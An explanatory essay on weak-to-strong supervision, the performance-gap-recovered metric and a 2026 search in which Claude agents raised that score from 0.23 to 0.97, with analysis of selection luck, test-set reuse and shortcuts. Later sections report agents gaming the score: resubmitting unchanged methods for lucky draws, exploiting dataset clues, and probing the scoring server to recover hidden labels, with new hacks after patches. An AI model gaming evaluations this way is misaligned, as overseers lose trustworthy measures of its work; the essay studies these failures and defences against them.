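# Score-maximizing search versus understanding why an oversight method works

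## Weak supervision, hidden labels and the score

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a more capable AI model using only labels or judgements from a less capable one. It belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. Researchers study it as a small-scale version of a problem they expect to face, in which people may have to supervise AI systems that are better than they are at the work being supervised.

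In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, people rate the model's answers and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably judge whether that code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Their ratings would contain mistakes, and it is unclear how a model trained on those ratings would behave.

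If nobody can check a strong system's answers, an experiment cannot show whether a method of supervising it worked. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a task whose answers somebody knows and keeping those answers from the supervisors. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed an approach of this kind, which researchers now call sandwiching. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, on medical questions for instance, and experts who know the answers take part only at the end, to grade the result. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a first, simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using the answer keys of two existing tests in place of the experts.

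Burns and colleagues replaced the non-experts as well, using a small model as the supervisor, so the experiment needs no recruits and works with any pair of models. They first fine-tune a small pretrained model (train it further on one narrow task) using correct answers to half of a dataset. This model, the weak teacher, then labels the other half, which it has not seen, and gets many items wrong. Next they fine-tune a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the teacher's labels, including the errors. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. The accuracy of this copy is the ceiling, meant to represent everything the large model knows about the task.

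The researchers then score all three models on the same test against the correct answers, called gold labels in machine learning. The labels are hidden if the person or program developing the method cannot see them and they are used only to compute the score. Hiding them matters because a real overseer of a superhuman system would have none. In the 2023 study, the labels were only partly hidden. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against them many times while improving the methods, but set aside GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language datasets until the methods were settled.

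### Performance gap recovered

The score that comes out of this is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − teacher accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − teacher accuracy)

If a teacher gets 60% of the test right and the ceiling is 80%, the gap is 20 points. A student that reaches 75% has recovered 15 of those points, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. PGR is below 0 if the student does worse than its teacher and above 1 if it does better than the ceiling.

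Training pushes the student to reproduce the teacher's labels, but a student that did this perfectly would share all of the teacher's errors and score 0. The research group EleutherAI pointed this out when it repeated the experiment on openly available models. To score well, the student's answers must differ from the teacher's labels where those labels are wrong.

Dividing by the gap puts easy and hard tasks on one scale, but it also magnifies small errors. Suppose the student's measured accuracy is off by 2 points, which is roughly the error expected from chance on a test of 500 questions (at 75% accuracy, one standard error is 1.9 points). That error changes PGR by 2/20, or 0.10, when the gap is 20 points, and by 2/5, or 0.40, when the gap is 5 points. With the 5-point gap, a student whose true PGR is 0.75 could measure as 0.35 or 1.15.

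Errors in the ceiling and in the teacher's accuracy also change PGR. If the ceiling is measured too high by a small amount e, PGR drops by about e × PGR / gap. The same error in the teacher's accuracy lowers PGR by about e × (1 − PGR) / gap. For a method with a PGR near 1, an error in the ceiling therefore changes the score almost as much as an equal error in the student's accuracy. A ceiling that is too low, perhaps because somebody trained the ceiling model carelessly, raises the PGR of every student that beats its teacher.

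In practice, the gap between the teacher and the ceiling is sometimes small. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) included a pair in which Mistral-7B taught Llama3-8B, an open model of about the same size. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the teacher scored 11.6% and the ceiling was 12.6%. On two other datasets the teacher beat the ceiling (89.4% against 89.1% in one case), which makes the denominator negative and the PGR meaningless. EleutherAI dropped four of its 25 datasets because all three models were nearly perfect on them. It makes sense to pick models that are far apart in ability, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues did for the 2026 search by AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which later sections discuss.

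Even when the gap between teacher and ceiling is large, PGR can be misleading for comparing different models. In a side experiment on image recognition, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, to teach two stronger vision models. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42. The second student is more accurate and improved on its teacher by almost twice as much, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is much higher. When the teacher, ceiling and test are fixed, PGR is just accuracy on a different scale, so it ranks methods exactly as accuracy would.

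### The 2023 experiments

Burns and colleagues published their results in December 2023, with models that later ones have long since overtaken, and the numbers are now history. The design and the metric stayed in use. (OpenAI helped them along: in OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the public announcement, the company released code and offered $10 million in research grants.)

The models all came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. There were three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 standard datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, converted into yes-or-no questions. In the chess task, the model had to give the best first move in a puzzle. The third task, reward modelling, was to predict which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. It was the closest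 of the three to alignment work, because RLHF uses such predictions to train assistants.

With plain fine-tuning on the teacher's labels, students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but the margins varied widely. On the language tasks, PGR was above 0.2 even when a tiny teacher supervised a huge student, and it was often above 0.5 for the largest students. In chess, it was close to 0 with the smallest teachers and could pass 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size. For a given teacher, larger students recovered more of the gap on the language tasks but less in chess. Results were poor in reward modelling, where PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

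They then tried several changes to the training method, one of which greatly improved results on the language tasks. Ordinary training pulls the student's prediction towards the teacher's label. The new method, which they called the auxiliary confidence loss, pulls it towards a mixture of that label and the student's own current best guess, rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, that guess ends up with three quarters of the weight. This lets the student keep an answer it is confident in when the teacher disagrees. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For small students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

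No method worked in every setting. Training in stages, with each model teaching the next larger one, helped in chess but hardly helped on language tasks and did nothing for reward modelling. Extra training on the text of the chatbot conversations, without the human preferences, raised the PGR of reward models by 0.1 to 0.2. The paper presents its methods as proofs of concept.

Another result helps explain why the gold labels have to stay hidden. A student's true accuracy often rose during training and then fell as the student began to learn the teacher's mistakes. Stopping at the peak therefore gives a better student, but finding the peak takes gold labels. Using gold labels for this one decision raised PGR on the language tasks by 0.10, a sizeable gain, compared with choosing the stopping point from the teacher's labels. The team called this cheating and did not count it as a method.

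EleutherAI replicated the basic effect on all 21 of its usable datasets, using a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21, too weak a result to rule out chance, and none of the other proposed improvements helped consistently. This is consistent with the 2023 figures, since Burns and colleagues had also seen little benefit at about that size. A method's effect on PGR at one scale is therefore a poor guide to its effect at another, at least until someone knows what the effect depends on.

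### Whether it worked, and why

Burns and colleagues proposed that strong students can beat their teachers because a large pretrained model may already have most of the relevant knowledge. The teacher's labels, though many are wrong, only need to show the model which task to apply that knowledge to. Alignment researchers use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to use what it already has. On this account, the student should do well when the task is easy for it to pick out and the teacher's errors are hard for it to copy.

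The team tested the second half of that idea by making the errors trivial to copy. They added the teacher's judgment to every question, as a remark that the speaker thinks the answer is correct or incorrect. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. Improving the score would not have revealed this. The team had to guess the cause and design an experiment that would make the method fail if the guess was right.

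A reported PGR shows whether a method raised the score on a given dataset with a given pair of models, but not why. The confidence loss is an example. It rounds the student's guesses to yes or no, using a threshold set so that exactly half of each batch of examples counts as yes. This suits these datasets because the researchers had balanced them to contain about as many correct answers as incorrect ones. Burns and colleagues report that setting the threshold this way made little difference for most models and datasets but helped significantly in a few settings. In those settings, some of the gain came from how the team had prepared the data, and the rest presumably came from what the student knew. The PGR doesn't separate these two sources. The difference shows only when someone applies the method to data with an unknown share of correct answers, where, as Burns and colleagues note, the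 threshold would have to come from the weak teacher's own predictions.

They wrote that aligning superhuman models where the stakes are high would take an extremely high degree of trust: "We will not get this from strong benchmark performance alone." They said people would also need to understand precisely when and why a method works. The first open question they listed was why their own results were good on language tasks and poor on reward modelling. Theorists are still working on the general problem. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes even the role of pretraining, on which the elicitation account rests, as under-explored. The score has improved much faster than the theory, rising from 0.23 to 0.97 on one dataset in the agent search that Wen and colleagues reported in April 2026.

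## How agents search for a higher score

The 2026 search used nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, running as agents that could write code, train other models and decide what to do next. Anthropic calls them automated alignment researchers, or AARs. Their job was to raise PGR without seeing the gold labels.

Wen and colleagues chose Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters, as the weak teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion, as the strong student. Both models are openly available. The teacher still beats guessing despite its size, and both models are small enough to fine-tune in less than two hours, which matters because the length of a run limits how many ideas the agents can try.

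The team built three datasets of questions with two possible answers. In chat preference, the model picks the better of two chatbot replies, much like the reward modelling task on which the 2023 methods did poorly. In math verification and coding verification, it judges whether a solution is correct. Each dataset has an ordinary test set and a second one that differs from the training data. The second set comes from other benchmarks for chat, the American competition AIME for math, and harder programming problems for code.

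The agents searched only on the chat preference dataset. On the math and code datasets, they found ways to work out the labels without using the weak teacher or the student's own knowledge, so a high score there might not have come from weak supervision. Wen and colleagues held out math and code to check whether methods from the chat search worked elsewhere.

### One cycle of the search

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment with helper code for training models and working versions of earlier methods. As an invented example that uses only steps available to the agents, suppose an agent's hypothesis is that the teacher's confident labels are more reliable than its less confident ones. The agent can start with a test that takes little compute, such as checking whether the untrained student agrees with the teacher more often when the teacher is confident. If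 the result looks promising, the agent fine-tunes the student on the confident labels, has it answer the test questions, and sends the answers to a server outside the sandbox. The server compares them with the gold labels and returns a PGR. The agent reviews the score and its training records, posts its findings on a forum that all nine agents share, and uploads its code. Then it revises the method, drops it, or builds on something another agent has posted.

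Wen and colleagues did not prescribe this order. In earlier versions they imposed a fixed sequence (propose ideas, plan, write code, test it, train, analyse, repeat), and the agents did worse. The sequence pushed them into full training before they had checked the assumption an idea rested on. The agents also did much worse when Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, since the pool leaned heavily towards a few approaches and many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. When agents shared results through a search tool, they typed in keywords and missed findings they hadn't known to look for. Copying every finding into every sandbox worked better. These results come from development runs, which the team did not repeat at full scale.

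### From 0.23 to 0.97

For a human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preference. The first was plain training on the teacher's labels, and the second used only the labels the teacher was confident about. The third, unsupervised elicitation, gets labels from the strong model itself. In the fourth, critic training, the strong model learns to write critiques that help the weak one judge. The two authors' best PGR was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, using a total of 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

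That difference is large, but the people and the agents had different tasks. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days put in a little over 100 hours, against the agents' 800. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents started from those methods and could try anything. The two people also co-wrote the study, rather than being an outside team trying to win.

The agents also got many more attempts at the score. They could submit as often as they liked, and 800 hours is enough time for at least 400 training runs, even if each agent runs only one at a time. Picking the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that this applies to their best method, which was the top one of roughly 150 in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up in which agents tried to train faults such as deception out of models.

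If 400 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the top score would be about three standard errors too high. That is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, as in the earlier example with a 20-point gap. The agents beat the people by 0.74, so picking the luckiest of 400 scores can't explain most of the difference, though an agent that builds each new attempt on the luckiest earlier one can gain more from chance. The best method also beat the human-tuned ones on math and code, where the agents had not searched.

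Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, is fairly modest about the result. It says that the team deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems are much less neat.

### Assigned directions and the spread of ideas

The researchers gave each agent in that run a short, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or reweighting the training data. People therefore supplied some of the diversity, as Clark points out in *Import AI 454*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research.

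A second team of nine agents got no directions. According to Anthropic, it still scored almost three times the human baseline of 0.23, or a bit under 0.69. Most of the first team's gain over the baseline evidently didn't depend on the directions, but the last 0.3 or so may have.

To measure how widely each team was looking, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as data filtering, ensembles and self-training (training the student on its own predictions). They then computed the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices over time:

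H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Entropy is 0 bits when all agents are in one family and about 3.2 bits when nine agents are in nine different ones. The team without directions soon crowded into a few families, including self-training, and its entropy fell sharply, while with directions the ideas stayed spread out.

The evidence that diversity raised the score is thin. Each condition had only one team, and the directions may have helped by pointing the agents to good places to look, whether or not they made the agents' approaches more diverse. Chen and colleagues found no benefit from giving five agents different ideas written by human researchers, and in their runs the score kept climbing while diversity stayed flat or fell slightly. However, the agents in the follow-up ran on a newer model, surveyed the literature first, and received specific ideas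 instead of the vague directions given to the April agents, and these differences could matter.

Adding more agents doesn't reliably help either. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that improves a math model's training code. Its results did not improve steadily as the number of parallel workers rose from one to two to four. A little parallel work seemed to add useful variety, but a larger group could end up making similar small improvements.

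*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison of six research agents that differ in how they choose what to try next. All six used the same language model (GPT-5.4) and the same code editor. Each agent ran three times on each of 18 machine-learning tasks, with 100 experiments per run. The score is the improvement over a starting method, as a share of the metric's full range. The simplest agent, Autoresearch, keeps a change only if it raises the measured result. It averaged 0.192, almost the same as The AI Scientist v2 (0.193), which explores a branching tree of ideas and keeps a journal. OpenEvolve, which maintains a population of programs and mutates them, averaged 0.151.

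Across all 324 runs, the variety of solutions an agent tried had almost no correlation with its final result (rank correlation 0.01). Agents that improved early tended to finish higher. Moving far from the starting code and keeping to a few consistent directions were also linked to higher finishes, but only weakly.

Zou and colleagues suggest that the best strategy depends on how common improvements are. Greedy climbing does well when many small changes help but gets stuck when few do. They built an agent that climbs greedily and branches out once progress stalls, and it averaged 0.208, better than any of the six. The April result would fit this explanation if the second team reached nearly 0.69 through easy gains and further gains required ideas it was unlikely to reach by default. This is only a guess, and testing it would require several teams per condition.

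### Blind search and diagnosis

A search procedure can try a method, score it, and use only the score to decide what to try next. Evolutionary search, which selects and mutates methods according to their scores, can work this way. Wen and colleagues prefer agents that also look at what happened during training, a preference that again comes from the development runs. In their example, a method gets a negative PGR because its gradient norms explode, meaning that the updates to the model's parameters become so large that training fails. Evolutionary search that uses only the bad score might abandon the whole approach. An agent that reads the training log can find the fault, change the settings and rerun the method, and may then get a strong result.

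Blind search, which uses only the settings tried and their scores, is still very good at some jobs. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared classical blind algorithms with methods that use a language model. Each method tuned the training of a small language model, with 24 hours of GPU time per run. When the search covered only 14 settings, such as learning rates and the number of layers, the classical algorithms clearly beat the language-model methods. The best classical algorithm, TPE, reduced the small model's prediction error from about 0.991 to 0.9768, while the best language-model method, running on a 27-billion-parameter model, reached 0.9862. Two of the language-model methods ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their trials, compared with 56% for random guessing. They apparently learned little from these failures,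 even though the language model could see every earlier one.

Language models did better when they could rewrite the training code freely. Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as in the April search, reached 0.9770, and its difference from TPE is far smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which a classical algorithm keeps track of the search and, on about 30% of trials, passes its current state to Claude, which can override the algorithm's proposal.

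The classical algorithms had an advantage in this test because Ferreira and colleagues had already chosen the 14 settings to tune and their ranges. No such list exists for weak-to-strong supervision, where agents search for a whole training procedure. The results of Zou and colleagues are also inconclusive. Their evolutionary agent did poorly, but Autoresearch, which also keeps or rejects changes by score alone, did very well. Both rely on a language model to propose changes, so unlike TPE, they don't choose what to try from past scores alone.

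An agent that diagnoses a failed run understands, in a limited sense, something that a blind search doesn't. Suppose it concludes that the run failed because the gradients exploded. That claim about the cause implies that smaller updates should fix the problem, which the agent can test by rerunning. The lesson is also useful for other methods, since gradients can explode in many kinds of training runs.

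But knowing why a run broke doesn't answer the question left over from the 2023 work, which was why a student trained on faulty labels ends up better than its teacher, and when it won't. Agents also have less reason to look for that answer, because a low score prompts them to look for a cause and a high score doesn't. Wen and colleagues do report that their agents usually removed parts of a method to see which ones contributed. This comes closer to answering the question, but it shows which parts help rather than why they help.

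The hidden labels make this harder. The invented agent that trusts the teacher's confident labels depends on the teacher being right more often when it is confident, and without gold labels the agent can't check this directly. It can check whether the student agrees with the teacher, but both may make the same mistakes. Otherwise it has to rely on PGR, which could also rise for other reasons. For instance, training on fewer examples may have given the student less time to learn the teacher's errors.

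In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 12 hours and eight GPUs per run to improve on the best published models for 20 scientific benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 worked for nearly all of the 12 hours, inspecting logs and analysing results before each new round. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, committed early to one long script and waited for it to finish. Opus improved on the published results by 10.4% on average and Codex by 4.4%. This fits the idea that diagnosis helps, although the two agents also run on different models. Most of Opus's changes were ordinary engineering, such as learning-rate schedules, bigger models and longer training. It rarely made changes that drew on the particular scientific problem.

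### Inventing methods and recombining them

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that agents that only adjusted numbers within a fixed design would offer little beyond classical tools. Zhong and colleagues studied agents that did more than this, but usually with existing components, and they call this "auto-engineering, not auto-research". On a benchmark about power flow in electrical grids, Opus added a form of the evaluation metric to the training objective, raised one weight from 0.1 to 0.3 and switched to a standard learning-rate schedule, which together cut the error by 64.4%. On a set of Mars images, it raised the score for detecting cones from 16.5 to 30.4 by replacing one well-known detector with another.

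Some of this seems to be habit. When Opus was given add-on guidance for coming up with ideas and managing experiments, its average gain rose to 20.1%, and its changes became more varied and closer to the problem. This is a little at odds with the April finding that imposed structure hurts. Perhaps guidance that leaves an agent free to choose its next step works differently from a sequence it has to follow.

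Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, measured how much agents' methods differ from human ones. They picked six tasks, from telling bird species apart in photos to forecasting the weather, and collected 327 human reference methods. They broke these methods into modules and listed the options people have used for each. Then they described every agent-designed method in the same terms and measured its distance from the nearest human method as the number of modules that differed. A distance of 0 means that the agent's method matches an existing human design, apart from numerical settings and code details. Six agents worked on each task with and without a supplied set of papers, giving 72 configurations with up to ten solutions each.

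Of the agents' methods, 45.3% matched a human design exactly and another 28.4% differed in one module. Only 3.2% did not fit the scheme, and none of those ranked in the top quarter for its task. Ten configurations matched or beat the best human result, eight of them on the same task, classifying emotions in text. In all ten, the best method was an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models. The agents also reused designs. Each configuration had up to ten solutions, but the median configuration covered only 3.5 distinct designs.

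The scheme defined "human-derived" somewhat broadly. If an agent made a new choice within an existing module, Yang and colleagues added that choice to the scheme, so a partly new method could still count as human-derived. But only 4.7% of the individual choices were new in this way, so this doesn't affect the result much. The lack of a human baseline is a bigger problem. People's papers also mostly recombine known parts, and it would help to know how much each new human method differed from earlier ones.

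Yang and colleagues think the agents based these designs on what the language models had learned in pretraining. In the 60 configurations with internet access, the agents searched for existing methods only twice and opened 5.4% of the papers they received. Chen and colleagues saw a similar preference for familiar methods in agents that did start from a literature survey. On sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, 98% of the proposed methods followed the same published approach.

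Differing from human designs did not help much by itself. MLEvolve was the exception to the general pattern, and 57.2% of its methods differed from the nearest human design in at least three modules. It ranked last of the six agents overall. On the weather task, however, the best agent-designed method differed from the nearest human design in three modules and beat the human record.

A PGR of 0.97 is therefore not evidence that the April agents discovered a new principle. Wen and colleagues call a few of the methods "alien" but describe most as simple and intuitive, with familiar ingredients such as consistency checks and probability theory. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. That is plausible here because the two authors had tuned only four methods, so many good combinations of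 known parts may have been untried.

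## What a high score can mean

An agent search can reach a PGR of 0.97 in at least four ways. The method may work generally, on other datasets and with other models. It may work only on the dataset or with the pair of models that the agents used. It may be one of many attempts and have scored high because its measurement error happened to be positive. Or it may have used information about the gold labels that came from somewhere other than the teacher or the student's own knowledge.

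More than one of these causes can apply at once, since a good method can also have a lucky run. The score looks the same in every case, so telling them apart requires further experiments.

| Possible cause | Test | Result if this is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | Rerun the finished method with new random seeds, on new questions from the same source | The score falls back towards that of similar attempts |
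| Leaked label information | Block the suspected route, for example by rebuilding the questions so that a clue no longer predicts the answer | The score drops sharply, even on the same subject |
| Tuning to one dataset or model pair | Use the method unchanged on other datasets, teachers and students | The score holds on new questions from the original source but falls elsewhere |
| A method that works generally | Run all three tests | The score holds up in each |

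### Luck among many attempts

A measured score is the method's true score plus an error, which comes from the particular test questions and from randomness in training. The error is as likely to be negative as positive for a method picked in advance, but it is usually positive for the top scorer out of many, because a positive error makes a method more likely to score highest.

Suppose that 150 methods all have a true PGR of 0.60 and that each measurement has a standard error of 0.05. Most of the scores will fall between 0.50 and 0.70, but the highest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.65 standard errors above the mean, or 0.13. The winner therefore scores about 0.73, and if someone reruns it with new seeds and new questions, its score should drop back to about 0.60. The inflation grows slowly with the number of methods, from 0.08 with 10 to 0.16 with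 1,000.

Real methods differ in quality, which makes the inflation smaller. If the true PGRs in the example also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the winner would seem about 0.19 better than average, and half of that would be real. A shared test set also reduces the inflation. If the questions happen to be easy, every method gains, so the shared error doesn't help any of them win. With a correlation of 0.75 between the errors, the winner's false advantage shrinks from 0.13 to about 0.07. The shared error remains in every score, though, and a rerun on the same questions won't reveal it, so the test for luck needs new questions as well as new seeds.

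*Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated machine learning, measured how much luck inflates the best test score in a search. On 58 classification datasets, it compared that score with the test score of the candidate that a separate validation set would have picked. The average difference was 0.11 percentage points after 2 candidates, 0.13 after 10 and 0.27 after 80, although only a minority of the searches reached 80. With a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, 0.27 points is about 0.01 of PGR. As with the 400 attempts considered earlier, luck of this size can't explain the April rise from 0.23 to 0.97.

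Luck has more influence on which method comes first, because the top scores are often close together. *The Leaderboard Lottery* reports simulations based on a public leaderboard of language models. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the reported winner was truly the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. In the April search, another method reached 0.93. If the standard error is about 0.05, a difference of 0.04 is too small to show which method is better.

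A dispute over Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better reply, shows how fresh data reduces the bias from picking the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one company had privately tested 27 variants of its model, and argued that choosing the best score biases the ranking. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the advantage at about 11 rating points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of comparisons instead of 50%. LMArena runs the leaderboard, so it has an interest in reporting a small advantage, but its main argument is sound. The advantage fades as new votes come in, because those votes had no part in choosing the winner.

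Agents can also seek a lucky score deliberately. In the follow-up study on faults such as deception, Chen and colleagues had a monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, and it flagged 39 of them (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one flagged method reached the top three for its task, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

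### Reusing one test set

The example of the 150 methods assumes that somebody chose all of them before scoring any. An agent instead uses each score to decide what to try next. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, and it can inflate a score far more than picking the best of a fixed list.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, explain why. The usual guarantees about test scores hold for a method that doesn't depend on the test data. A method shaped by earlier scores does depend on that data, including whatever is unusual about those particular questions. If the methods are fixed in advance, the number of test questions needed to score them all accurately grows with the logarithm of the number of methods, so going from 100 methods to 10,000 only doubles it. If each method can depend on earlier scores, the number of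 questions needed can, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the number of methods, so the same increase multiplies it by 100.

An agent can overfit to a test set even when the labels are hidden. The server computes every score from the labels, so every score carries a little information about them. An agent that keeps only the changes that raised its score will gather this information, even if it doesn't mean to cheat. Some of the changes it keeps are real improvements, and others just happen to suit this test set.

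Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the effect on pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 test records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the test set was over 63%.

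With a 20-point gap, those 13 false points would be worth 0.65 of PGR. In principle, adaptive reuse could explain most of a rise like the one in April, though plain luck could not. However, the simulated analyst checked 10,000 attributes against the test set one by one, which gave it much more detailed feedback than the hundreds of overall scores that nine agents might collect in five days.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that allowing unlimited submissions made their test set essentially a validation set, meaning data that researchers use to choose between methods. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. The 0.97 score was also measured on questions that had guided the search.

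One remedy is to return less information. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard for machine-learning competitions that releases a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so participants learn nothing from small changes in score. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, k. With the Ladder, it is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), where n is the number of test questions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's worst-case error by 10 but raises the Ladder's bound by only about a quarter.

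Returning less information may not slow the search. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tried a stricter version in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using research agents based on Claude on eight datasets that included reward modelling. The agents learned only whether each submission beat the best so far, and they did at least as well as agents that saw the full score. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, the final model's measured accuracy is within 4.7 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 95% confidence. On a 20-point gap, that is 0.24 of PGR. The guarantee is loose, but it would have been enough to rule out adaptive reuse as the main cause of a rise of 0.74. It doesn't cover the April search, because the agents there saw every score in full.

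### Noise or memorization

An agent may have overfitted the search data if its results look better during the search than on a final test. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *AIRA2*, using agents that enter 30 past competitions from the website Kaggle. Earlier studies had found that such agents got worse in long runs and blamed overfitting. But in those studies the agents scored their own models, on data splits that could change between attempts. A bug or an easy split could produce a falsely high score, and the search would then build on it.

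When the team recreated that arrangement, progress stalled. On average, the agents ranked at the 56.8th percentile of the competition leaderboards after 24 hours and the 56.3rd after 72. The team then kept the data splits fixed, hid the labels and had a separate program do the scoring. One tenth of the labelled data guided the search, and another tenth served only to choose the final model. With these changes, the agents reached the 71.8th percentile after 24 hours and the 76.0th after 72.

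This improvement alone doesn't show whether noise or memorization caused the earlier decline, because the new arrangement guards against both. So Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tested choosing the final model by its search score. If the agents had been memorizing the search data, the test results of models chosen this way should have got worse over time. Instead, they kept improving, and differed only marginally from the results with the unseen tenth. The team concluded that noise had caused the decline, but warned that real overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

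This makes it less likely that the April agents simply fitted their test questions, but the Kaggle agents had correct labels for 80% of the data, so they could improve their models without relying on the search score. The April agents' only legitimate access to gold labels was through the PGR, so they had more to gain from extracting information from it.

### Shortcuts and leaks

Wen and colleagues tried to remove obvious clues from their datasets before the search. For the coding questions, they balanced correct and incorrect solutions at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty alone would not predict the label. But the agents found other clues. On math, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and had the student pick that answer without using the teacher. On code, the agents worked out which solutions came from the same language model, and then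 which of these groups contained more correct ones. They could do this because the researchers had collected solutions from several models to avoid favouring one model's style. Agents also wrote tests for the solutions and ran them, which on a coding task is close to looking up the answer.

Picking the most common answer is a sensible way to get math problems right, but a high PGR that comes from it is no evidence about weak supervision, because the student would do just as well if the teacher's labels were random. Rerunning the method with random labels would test for this. If the PGR stays high, the teacher contributed little. But that wouldn't prove the agent used a shortcut, since the student may have relied on its own knowledge, which the April rules allowed.

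Some agents also used the scoring server's responses to recover a few of the hidden labels. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of searching. With looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and the same hacks came back. None of the researchers had predicted these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries involved.

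On math and code, the second test set, which differs from the training data, did not guard against shortcuts. Wen and colleagues report that high-scoring methods based on patterns in the dataset also did well on it. This is probably because the two test sets had different problems but were built in a similar way. The second math set comes from a harder competition, but if each problem comes with several candidate answers, the most common one may still usually be right. A better test would change the pattern, in this case by using problems on which the most common answer is wrong. A student that relied on the shortcut would then do worse than guessing, while one that could judge the solutions would still do well.

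This works only for a shortcut that somebody has already thought of. Bertran and colleagues have a more general test, which relies on an AI agent's ability to start again with no memory. One agent searches for a good method with the help of a validation set. A second condenses the method into a prompt of 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A third gets only this prompt and the training data, and tries to reproduce the result. If the original score depended on details of the validation labels, those details won't fit into the prompt and the advantage should disappear.

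For ordinary searches, prompts of 32 tokens largely reproduced their performance. The researchers then gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximize the validation result by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never used. These false gains disappeared in the reproductions. The test caught every case of exploitation and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest cases.

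However, the test would miss the math shortcut, because "Choose the most common answer" is well under 32 tokens and a fresh agent could follow it perfectly. Compression can show that a method doesn't depend on memorized labels, but a short rule can still rely on a quirk of the dataset.

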